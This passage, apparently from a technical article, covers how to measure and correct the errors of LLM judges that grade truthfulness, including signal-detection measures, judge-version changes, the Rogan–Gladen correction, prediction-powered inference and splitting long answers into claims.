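The average of the two criteria, about 0.12, is the bias toward "true". Half the difference between them, about 0.26, is the bias toward "yes", which favors "true" in one version and "false" in the other. Most of the apparent credulity in the first row comes from this bias toward "yes".

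Judges that choose between two answers can similarly favor an answer because of its position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that a judge could repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still have a severe position bias.

### Explanations that make judges more lenient

Cai and colleagues, whose 14 judges assessed answers to questions about images, held each answer fixed and changed only the text that came with it. The judges saw the image and the question but no reference answer. There were 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The table gives the average rates, with d′ and c recalculated from them:

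| Text accompanying the answer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| **Plain justification** | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| **Deliberately persuasive argument** | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The rejection rate fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points for wrong answers and by about 11 points for right answers. On average, ordinary justifications had as large an effect as arguments written to persuade.

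In the recalculated figures, the criterion moves toward "true" by 0.38 to 0.42. Cai and colleagues averaged the shifts of individual judges and got 0.39 to 0.45 (reported as negative because their c has the opposite sign). Average d′ rose by 0.04 to 0.09. The 95% intervals all include zero, but they also include increases of 0.2 or more, so discrimination may have changed somewhat.

Average accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges were not very good at this task. With a d′ of 0.54, even a neutral threshold would give only about 61% on a balanced set. When the judges answered the questions themselves, they were right 52% of the time.

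The effect depended on the content of the explanation. Generic text with no specifics about the answer moved the criterion by 0.08 in the opposite direction, toward "false". Reasoning borrowed from a different question moved it by 0.95 toward "false", and the judges rejected 54% of the right answers. Judges even accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text was generic.

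When the eight open-weight judges saw an explanation, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 points on average. It fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary judges. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers. Gemini became slightly more inclined to answer "false", by about the same amount for generic text as for relevant text, while GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

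Across ten judges, telling the judge in the prompt to be conservative about accepting answers increased rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and telling it to work out the answer first increased rejection by 13%. But the first instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's hit rate by 22.7 percentage points and lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0, so developers would have to test it on the judge they plan to use.

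### Accounts of checking that make judges stricter

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift in the other direction. Their five judges worked on 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that should meet several requirements, such as a low price and good food. A wrong recommendation violates exactly one of them. The judges had no reference answer, but they saw customer reviews that always included the one revealing the violation. Their instructions warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong and told them to verify its claims.

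The researchers changed only two things. One was the assistant's account of how it had checked its recommendation, which ranged from nothing to a long description with an additional claim of verification. The other was whether each review carried a label naming the restaurant it described. Three runs of every combination produced 4,551 usable judgments. Without the labels, the pooled results were:

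| Account of checking | Accuracy | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| **Short summary** | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| **Detailed** | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| **Detailed, with extra verification claim** | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The judges rejected nearly every wrong recommendation at every level, but the longer accounts led them to reject many more correct ones too. Between the first and last rows, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-next-80B, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 37% to 58% for Gemma 3-27B. The rates for two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, with no clear trend in either. Qwen3-next-80B's stated confidence did not help identify its mistakes. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when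 it correctly accepted one.

Hit rates this close to 100% make d′ and c hard to interpret. With a detailed account, the judges caught all of roughly 285 wrong recommendations, so the value of z(H) comes entirely from the correction for extreme rates. The same result, with an H of 100% and an F of 60%, gives very different values of d′ depending on the sample size:

| Wrong recommendations, all caught | d′ after log-linear correction |
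|---|---|
| **57** | 2.13 |
| **285** | 2.67 |
| **2,850** | 3.32 |

Without an account of checking, the judges missed about four of the 285. Eliminating those four misses is enough to raise d′ from 2.42 to 2.66 despite the extra false alarms, and it accounts for more than half of the recorded change in c.

The rise in false alarms doesn't depend on any correction. Chen, Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the threshold alone was responsible is less certain. If the true hit rate with a detailed account were 99%, which would be hard to distinguish from 100% with only 19 tasks, d′ would be about 2.1, lower than it was without the account. The detailed accounts may therefore have reduced discrimination by making correct recommendations look more suspicious. Repeating the experiment with subtler errors, which judges catch perhaps 80% of the time, would help to separate the two explanations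 because the hit rate could then rise as well as fall.

When judges saw the most elaborate account, labeling the reviews by restaurant reduced false alarms by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three most affected judges. The labels gave them better evidence, so much of this gain was probably in discrimination between true and false claims. Being unable to tell which restaurant a review described made up about 60% of the judges' stated reasons for wrong rejections without labels, and none with them. Longer accounts still did harm when reviews were labeled, raising false alarms from 25% to 65% for Qwen3-next-80B. In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the judge treated a requirement as failed when the reviews had only not confirmed it.

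### Why the two studies can both be right

The two studies used mostly different judges, but both tested Gemma 3-27B. Its criterion moved by 0.39 to 0.55 toward "true" in Cai and colleagues' experiment, but from −0.61 to −1.29, toward "false", in the restaurant experiment. The choice of model affects the size of the shift, but it can't fully explain the difference in direction.

The evidence probably explains part of the difference between the tasks. In the restaurant tasks, a written review clearly showed each error, and the judges caught almost all errors without any account of checking. A misleading account could therefore cause few additional misses unless it made a judge ignore plainly visible evidence. The image questions were much harder for the judges, so they could rely on an explanation's plausible description of the image in place of evidence they had failed to extract themselves.

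Persuasive explanations led judges to accept more wrong answers even on image questions they could usually answer themselves. On 70 easier image questions, the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own and rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers. When those answers came with persuasive explanations, the rejection rate fell to 77%, and it fell for 11 of the 14 judges.

The two kinds of text also differed in content. Cai and colleagues' explanations gave reasons why the answer fitted the image, while the accounts in the restaurant study mostly asserted that the assistant had checked each requirement. A judge told to verify everything therefore had more statements to verify. When the reviews didn't identify a restaurant or mention a requirement, the judge couldn't confirm those statements and often rejected the recommendation. The results for borrowed explanations in the image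 study fit this interpretation, since judges there also became much stricter when the text didn't match what they were looking at.

This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has tested each kind of text with each kind of evidence in one experiment. For now, developers can't assume that a judge will be more lenient with explanations than without them. They can check by grading a sample of claims with and without the accompanying text and comparing H and F.

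### When a new model replaces the judge

Companies regularly retire models, so a developer who tracks truthfulness over several years will have to change judges. Even a replacement that tells true claims from false ones equally well can alter the results. For example, if a developer switched from decision model 1 to the frontier model in Hobbs and Hinson's test and judged the same set of claims, 10% of them false, the share labeled "false" would rise from about 16% to 26% at those judges' average rates.

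A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets, most of which asked the judge to pick the better of two answers. Of 18 comparisons between neighboring models, only two showed a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both were between the two smallest Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. On one dataset, the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, was 76.9% accurate, slightly below the smallest model's 77.9%. No judge was best on every dataset.

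Stronger judges had weaker position bias on the dataset that tested it. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, compared with 12–15% for the MiniMax models. But paired tests don't measure a judge's threshold for calling a single claim true, so they can miss a change in that threshold that would disrupt a series of truthfulness scores.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three models gave to individual machine-learning research proposals, with every version scoring the same set. The scores measure quality rather than truth, but a judge that rates claims from 0 to 10 could fail in the same ways.

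| Change of judge | Effect on the average score | Separation of sound from flawed test proposals |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6** | More lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations | 1.88 → 3.17 |
| **Gemma 3 to 4** | Stricter on the test proposals by 0.3, no clear change on the main set | 1.00 → 3.92 |
| **Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2** | More lenient by 0.45 to 0.65, but scores collapsed | 0.73 → 0.24 |

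The new Qwen model was better at separating good from bad but also scored more leniently, which shows why discrimination and leniency need separate measures. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the main set the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would have noticed nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores. On code reviews, the same model distinguished between items normally.

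The remedy depends on how the scores changed. If the new judge keeps the items in the same order but scores them all higher, a developer can convert the old scores or move the threshold. If the order has changed, no conversion can recover the new ranking from the old scores, so the developer has to grade the old items again. If nearly all the scores are the same, the new judge is useless for that task as it stands. Zhang and Yang propose a rule for telling which has happened, using about 200 calls on items of known quality. The rule gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

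A similar number of labeled claims would be enough to test a truthfulness judge. With 100 false and 100 true claims and error rates like Grader A's, the standard error of c is 0.10 for each judge. A shift of 0.4 between the old judge and the new one would then be nearly three standard errors of the difference, even if their errors were unrelated. The same test would be much less sensitive to changes in discrimination, because d′ would have to differ by about 0.56 to reach significance.

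### Measuring a judge before relying on it

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct labels from a source other than the judge. Zhu shows that statistics computed without such labels can mislead. KR-20, a common reliability measure, was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. The score of 0.52 was therefore not evidence of a mediocre judge, since a perfect judge would have scored the same. KR-20 depended mainly on how much the answers differed from one another. In a simulation, changing the set of answers while keeping the judge's error rate the same moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

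Tests that look for only one kind of error are also easy to pass. Usami and colleagues gave two judges 102 pairs of identical answers, and neither judge ever claimed that one was better, whether its instructions were neutral or strict. The strict instructions were meant to prevent invented differences, but they made the judges miss more real ones. When the answers differed, strict instructions reduced the share of better answers identified from 82% to 59% for one judge and from 87% to 79% for the other. It would be a similar mistake to choose the truthfulness judge with the fewest false alarms without checking how many false claims it misses.

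A useful profile of a judge therefore gives H and F with their confidence intervals, and the d′ and c calculated from them, for claims from the source that the judge will grade. It should separate claims that the evidence contradicts from those that it merely fails to support, because the legal study found very different error rates for the two. It should also record how many replies were unreadable and how the parser handled them. Yang and colleagues could not fully interpret one of their experiments because they lacked this information. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points when pairs of judges debated which answer was better, but the program had recorded any unreadable first reply as a vote for the first answer and had not logged how often this happened.

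## From a grader's errors to a model's truthfulness score

Many people who use a truthfulness grader never look at its individual labels and only want to know what share of a model's claims are true. They usually report the share that the grader labeled true, which differs from the actual share unless the grader's misses and false alarms cancel out. Two graders can therefore give the same model very different scores.

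### The share of claims a grader labels true

Let p be the prevalence, the share of a model's claims that are false. The grader flags (labels "false") a share H of the false claims and a share F of the true ones. The total share it flags is

q = pH + (1 − p)F = F + p(H − F),

and the score it reports is 1 − q.

For a model that is right 90% of the time, p is 0.10. Grader A (H = 0.80, F = 0.20) correctly flags 8% of all claims and wrongly flags another 18%, so it reports a score of 74%. Grader B (H = 0.62, F = 0.02) correctly flags 6.2% and wrongly flags 1.8%, so it reports 92%.

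| Model's real accuracy | Score from Grader A | Score from Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 50% | 68% |
| **70%** | 62% | 80% |
| **90%** | 74% | 92% |
| **95%** | 77% | 95% |
| **100%** | 80% | 98% |

A model that was never wrong would score only 80% with A. In general, an imperfect grader overstates the accuracy of bad models and understates the accuracy of good ones. The two kinds of error cancel when p = F/(F + 1 − H), which is 50% for A and 5% for B. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with H = 0.70 and F = 0.10. This judge overstates the accuracy of models that are right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of better ones.

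A grader can therefore make many mistakes and still give nearly the right total. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and counted a title as a hallucination if it wasn't in the catalog. He used 201 human judgments to test several ways of checking whether a title was in the catalog. An LLM judge made 24 mistakes, but its 16 false alarms and 8 misses partly cancelled out, so it overstated the share of invented titles by only four percentage points. A popular text-matching rule accepted 27 of the 41 invented toys as real, and understated the share of invented toys by 28 points.

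Ravikumar chose the LLM judge because of this small net error. That makes sense for reporting a total, but how far the errors cancel depends on the mix of true and false claims. Grader B's errors cancel exactly for a model that is right 95% of the time, and B overstates the accuracy of a model that is right 50% of the time by 18 percentage points.

### How many of the flagged claims are false

People who act on individual labels need to know the precision, the share of flagged claims that are false. It equals pH/q. For the model that is right 90% of the time, A's precision is 8/26, or 31%, and B's is 6.2/8, or 78%. A labels 80% of all claims correctly, but most of its flags are wrong.

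Precision is easier to understand in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged claim is false = [p/(1 − p)] × (H/F).

Before the grader looks at a claim, the odds that it is false are 1 to 9. A flag from A multiplies those odds by 4, and a flag from B multiplies them by 31. False alarms matter a lot when false claims are rare. If A caught every false claim but kept its false-alarm rate, its precision would rise only from 31% to 36%. Halving its false-alarm rate would raise precision to 47%.

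Precision also falls as models improve, even if the grader stays the same. For a model that is right 99% of the time, only 4% of A's flags and 24% of B's would be correct. If a grader's flags become less reliable, the reason may be that the model has improved.

### Accuracy, F1, kappa and Youden's J

Researchers who have to choose between graders usually want a single number. F1 combines precision and H:

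F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

Cohen's κ takes the share of claims on which the grader agrees with the ground truth, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the largest value this difference could take. Youden's J is H − F. Balanced accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F, which equals (1 + J)/2, so it ranks graders in the same order as J.

| Measure | A, 50% of claims false | B, 50% false | A, 10% false | B, 10% false |
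|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| **Precision** | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| **F1** | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| **Cohen's κ** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| **Youden's J** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

F1 is higher for A on the balanced set and for B on the other, although neither grader has changed. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive, because it ignores correct rejections. In Ravikumar's study, a rule that accepted every title had an F1 of 0.78 when real titles were the positive class. That was higher than the F1 of one of the text-matching rules. The same rule would have an F1 of zero if invented titles were the positive class.

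Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that J is the right measure for choosing a judge to compare models. Suppose a judge has the same H and F on two models whose shares of false claims are p₁ and p₂. By the prevalence equation, the F terms cancel and

q₁ − q₂ = J × (p₁ − p₂).

The measured difference between two scores is the real difference multiplied by J. Graders A and B both have a J of 0.6, so with either one, an improvement from 90% to 95% shows up as three points instead of five.

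In one example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of the claims are violations that the judge should catch. One judge has H = 0.76 and F = 0.15, and the other has H = 0.57 and F = 0.08. The second judge scores higher on accuracy and F1, but the first has the higher J (0.61 to 0.49). Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges for ranking five models. In 75% of these, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked the models best, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But they drew each judge's H and F at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than guessing, and the results may be of little use for choosing between two decent judges.

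J also leaves out sampling noise. Suppose each grader checks 1,000 claims from a model that is right 90% of the time and 1,000 from one that is right 95% of the time. Both graders should find a three-point gap, but its standard error is 1.9 points for A and 1.1 for B, because B flags fewer claims. B would find a statistically significant difference about 78% of the time and A only about 34%. For small differences, what matters is the correlation between the grader's labels and the truth,

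ρ = J × √[p(1 − p) / q(1 − q)],

which is 0.41 for A and 0.66 for B when 10% of claims are false. In Collot and colleagues' example, the two judges have almost the same correlation (0.42 and 0.41), so the first judge's advantage is much smaller than J suggests.

### Fixed and movable thresholds

In a second example from Collot and colleagues, J and d′ favor different judges. The test set has 200 violations and 800 acceptable items. We can call the judges X and Y to avoid confusion with Graders A and B:

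| | H | F | Accuracy | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge X** | 0.25 | 0.025 | 83% | 0.225 | 1.28 |
| **Judge Y** | 0.20 | 0 | 84% | 0.200 | 2.39 |

Y made no false alarms, so its d′ depends on the log-linear correction. But 800 acceptable items are enough to put an upper limit of about 0.4% on Y's false-alarm rate. At that limit, d′ would still be 1.83, well above X's.

Collot and colleagues conclude that X is better. That follows if nobody can change the thresholds and the aim is to shrink differences between models as little as possible. But if Y outputs a probability, a developer can lower its threshold. With a neutral threshold and equal-variance bell curves, Y's J would be at least 0.64 and X's only 0.48. J measures a grader's performance at its current threshold, while d′ predicts its performance at other thresholds, provided the bell-curve model is roughly right.

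Even with fixed thresholds, the case for X is weak. The difference in J is 0.025, and its standard error is about 0.04 if the two judges' errors are unrelated. Y's labels also correlate more strongly with the truth at this prevalence (0.41 against 0.35), so Y would need fewer claims to detect a small difference between models.

Collot and colleagues recommend setting a movable threshold where J is highest. For Grader B, this means moving to the neutral threshold, which raises J from 0.60 to 0.76. But the move also produces more false alarms, and for models that are right about 90% of the time, these add enough noise to lower ρ from 0.66 to 0.58. B would then need about a third more claims to detect the same small improvement.

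### Correcting the score

If we know H and F, we can work backwards from the flagged share to the real one. Rearranging the prevalence equation gives

p = (q − F)/(H − F).

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For Grader A, p = (0.26 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.10. For Grader B, p = (0.08 − 0.02)/0.60 = 0.10. With the correction, both graders' results give the model's real accuracy of 90%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same formula and notes that it assumes H is greater than F.

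In practice, researchers have to estimate H and F from a calibration set, a sample of claims that people have labeled as well as the grader. If the grader checks n other claims and the calibration set contains m_f false claims and m_t true ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + p²H(1 − H)/m_f + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/m_t] / J².

Suppose A checks 1,000 claims, and people label another 200, of which 20 are false and 180 true. The standard error of the corrected score is then 5.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 100%. The uncorrected score of 74% has a standard error of only 1.4 points, so it looks precise even though it is 16 points too low.

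Dividing by J² makes the estimate much less precise when the grader is weak. If J were 0.3 instead of 0.6 and the numerator stayed about the same, the standard error would double. In A's case, nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from the labeled true claims, because the estimate depends heavily on F. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling a small pilot sample of true and false claims, then using the results to decide how many more of each to label.

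They tested the correction in simulations with H = 0.70 and F = 0.10. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the real accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw score almost never did, unless the model's accuracy was close to the point where the errors cancel. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. The correction reduced the average error for all six chatbots, but the confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

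If people are labeling 200 claims anyway, a developer could ignore the grader and estimate the model's accuracy directly from their labels. For a model that is right 90% of the time, 200 random claims give a standard error of 2.1 points, well below A's 5.3. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader with equal miss and false-alarm rates can beat human labels alone only if those rates are below about 15%, however many claims it checks. For a 90% accurate model, the limit is about 7%. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot comparisons was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set of comparisons.

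The correction can also produce a negative share of false claims, which is impossible. This happens when the grader flags a smaller share of claims than its estimated false-alarm rate, F. Ravikumar got negative estimates for three of the four models that recommended films. He attributes these to the calibration set, which had only three invented films, but the sign depends on F, which is estimated from the real films. There were about 40 real films, so a single false alarm would put F at 2.5%, above those three models' raw hallucination rates of 0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%.

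*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with the same problem by replacing negative estimates with zero. Its grader, GPT-5.4, looked for similar comments in scientists' and AI systems' reviews of papers and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. If it flagged less than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the estimate therefore became zero. But three errors in 94 pairs are also compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so an estimate of zero doesn't mean there were no similar comments.

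### Combining the grader with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human-labeled sample differently. Instead of estimating H and F, it measures how far the grader's total is off in that sample and subtracts the error from the total for the other claims:

p = q − (q_L − p_L),

where q_L is the share of the labeled sample that the grader flagged and p_L is the share that people found to be false. Suppose 10% of the labeled claims are false and Grader A flags 26% of them. A's total is 16 points too high in the sample, so PPI subtracts 16 points from the 26% that A flagged among the other claims and gets 10%.

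A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the grader:

p = p_L + λ(q − q_L).

If λ is 1, this is ordinary PPI. If λ is 0, it ignores the grader and uses only the human labels. The method estimates the λ that gives the smallest variance, which is about 0.23 for A and 0.61 for B in the following comparison. Each grader checks 1,000 claims from a model that is right 90% of the time, and people label another 200 chosen at random. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points:

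| Method | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| **Human labels only** | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| **Rogan–Gladen** | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| **PPI** | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| **PPI++** | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that for true-or-false labels no other method of this general kind beats PPI++ with the best λ. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few of them, and its software requires at least 15.

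The gains are modest even with PPI++. With unlimited claims for the grader to check, each human label is as useful as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels would be without the grader, or 1.2 for A and 1.8 for B. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however researchers correct for its errors. In their experiments, the savings were smaller still. This is a serious limit for developers of the most capable models, who may have no better model to use as a judge.

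PPI's one important disadvantage is that the labeled claims must have the same mix of true and false as the rest. Suppose a developer measures A on a balanced calibration set. A flags 50% of those claims and 50% are false, so PPI makes no correction and the model's score stays at 74%. B flags 32% of the balanced set, so PPI adds 18 points to the 8% that B flagged among the model's claims, and B's score also becomes 74%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives the correct score of 90%, because it uses only H and F, which Lee and colleagues assume stay the same when the mix changes.

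### Reusing one calibration for two models

If that assumption holds, a developer can measure H and F once, on one model's claims, and then use the Rogan–Gladen correction on every later model's scores without paying for more human labels. But a grader's error rates often depend on whose claims it is checking, as GPT-5-mini's did in the quiz test.

Suppose Grader A's usual rates hold for an old model that is right 90% of the time. A new model is right 95% of the time, but its style leads A to reject 25% of its true claims instead of 20%. A flags 27.75% of the new model's claims, giving it a raw score of 72.25%, below the old model's 74%. Correcting both scores with the old H and F gives 87% for the new model and 90% for the old one. The correction still ranks the old model higher, and it widens the false lead from 1.75 points to 2.9.

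To see why, let D be the real change in the share of false claims and δ the part of the change in the flagged share that comes from the grader's new error rates. Then

error in the raw comparison = δ − (1 − J)D,

error in the corrected comparison = δ/J.

The correction removes the shrinkage, but it also divides δ by J. In this example, D is −5 points and δ is 4.75 points, so the error rises from 6.75 points to 7.9 points. When two models are equally accurate, there is no shrinkage to remove, so the correction can only magnify δ.

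Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two larger ones, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. For the shared calibration, he measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points:

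| Method | Math, Mistral judge | Biology, Mistral judge | Biology, Gemma 4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real difference** | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| **Raw scores** | −4.6 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| **Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration** | −8.9 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| **Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations** | −3.7 | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| **PPI++** | −0.9 | +14.9 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was better, but Qwen had higher raw scores, and the shared calibration made Qwen's false lead two to three times as large. With the Mistral judge, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −49 to −19 points, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the incorrect ranking.

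The judges' false-alarm rates explain most of this. Mistral Large rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers but only 1% of Qwen's. Because the correction used Qwen's rate, it counted nearly all the extra rejections as real errors and estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, when it was actually 77%. Mistral Large's J was also low, at 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3.

Separate calibrations took twice as many human labels and removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval for the Mistral judge ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right with no more labels than the shared calibration, but it greatly overstated Gemma 3's lead. When Fiedler tried it with two sizes of calibration set, three of the four intervals for biology did not contain the real difference. He concludes that people should doubt every estimate when J is this low.

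Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. The math results show that this check isn't enough. Mistral's J was 0.40 for Gemma 3 and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could be due to chance, but the shared calibration still gave Qwen a significant lead when the models were practically tied. PPI++ doesn't solve the problem of a shared calibration either, because adjusting it to work with labels from another model requires λ to equal 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

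The same problem arises when developers compare a new version of a system with the last one. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied AI agents that fix software bugs. Judges read each fix and decided whether it worked, and automated tests supplied the ground truth. This isn't quite the same as judging a factual claim, though "this fix works" is also either true or false. Li made 60 comparisons, using three judges and 20 pairs of agents. The difference between two agents' raw scores was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the newer agent's score with the judge's error rates on the older one raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate.

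Part of the increase comes from noise, since the judges' median J on these pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38. But in simulations of judges whose errors didn't depend on the agent, the correction increased the average error by only about 70%, compared with fivefold in the real data. Li could collect only part of the data for a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, and on that part the error rose much less, from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

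On the same tasks, all three judges also accepted failed fixes more often from stronger agents than from weaker ones, with miss rates 21 to 26 points higher for the better half of the agents. If factual claims behave the same way, H will fall as models improve, and a calibration made on last year's model will overstate this year's accuracy. The tests were not a perfect ground truth, and another model, GPT-5.5, disputed the "failed" label on 23% of the failed fixes that most judges had accepted. But it didn't dispute the label more often for stronger agents, so wrong labels don't obviously explain the difference.

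Li recommends having people or tests check both versions on the same sample of tasks. With 80 tasks, adding the judge through PPI++ made the confidence intervals only about 5% narrower, so most of the precision came from the checked tasks.

### When the grader flags nothing

Every correction needs some signal from the grader. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an AI agent that took food and drink orders for a coffee company in Singapore. An automatic gate decided whether each test conversation passed. It failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects, including mistakes in handling orders as well as false statements.

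With q = 0, the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes −F/(H − F). This is zero if the gate never raises false alarms and negative if it sometimes does. If the gate can't detect these defects at all, H and F are both zero and the formula is 0/0, since the gate's output is the same whether there are no defects or hundreds.

The cause was partly a mistake in how the gate was connected to the LLM judge. The judge read the conversations and scored their quality, but the gate ignored the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and the gate passed all 125. A developer who looked only at the gate's results might have blamed the judge for missing problems it had flagged.

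Zhang and colleagues also show how uncertain the correction would be if such a gate did flag something. If it flagged 10% of conversations and caught 20% of the defective ones, the corrected defect rate would be 50% with F at zero but 33% with F at 5%, and they had not measured F. PPI would fail more safely, because a gate that never flags anything has q = q_L = 0, so PPI returns the defect rate that people found in the labeled sample.

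## Long answers that contain many claims

A short quiz answer needs one label, so we can count how many answers a grader got right or wrong. A biography or a medical explanation can be divided into claims in more than one way. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" could be one claim, two (the place and the year), or three if "Marie Curie was born" counts. H and F are shares of claims, so they depend on how someone divides the text.

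### Splitting an answer into claims

Most graders of long answers still follow the method that Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in *FActScore* (2023). The researchers asked three language models for biographies, split each biography into "atomic facts" (short sentences with one piece of information each) and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%. Its sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

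SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. It discards claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It searches for evidence, with up to five queries per claim.
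5. It labels each claim as supported or not, and a program combines the labels into a score.

Restoring a claim's context can mean adding missing times, causes and comparisons as well as replacing pronouns, as the procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* does. Graders can instead be shown the whole answer alongside each claim, but this can make them accept claims too readily. Adding the question and full answer to the evidence raised the share of claims that LLM-jp-4, an open model, labeled "supported" from 54% to 93%. The shares for two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, changed much less.

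Researchers have not agreed on how much a single claim should contain. A grader may accept a claim with several parts on evidence for only one of them, an error that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found repeatedly. Very small claims can lose the context that gave them their meaning, so *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests checking each one a second time with the original in view. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites evidence that the best size depends on the grader. In DeepFact, Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by grading whole sentences, and they count a sentence as bad if any part of it is bad.

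### How the split changes H, F and the score

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband Pierre and Henri Becquerel. In 1911 she won a second Nobel Prize, in Medicine, and she died in 1944." The last sentence contains two errors, since the second prize was in Chemistry and she died in 1934.

A grader notices the wrong year of death but not the wrong prize. It also wrongly believes that Becquerel had no share in the 1903 prize. With the same knowledge, it gets very different results from three ways of dividing the answer:

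| Split | True claims | False claims | H | F | Real score | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three sentences** | 2 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
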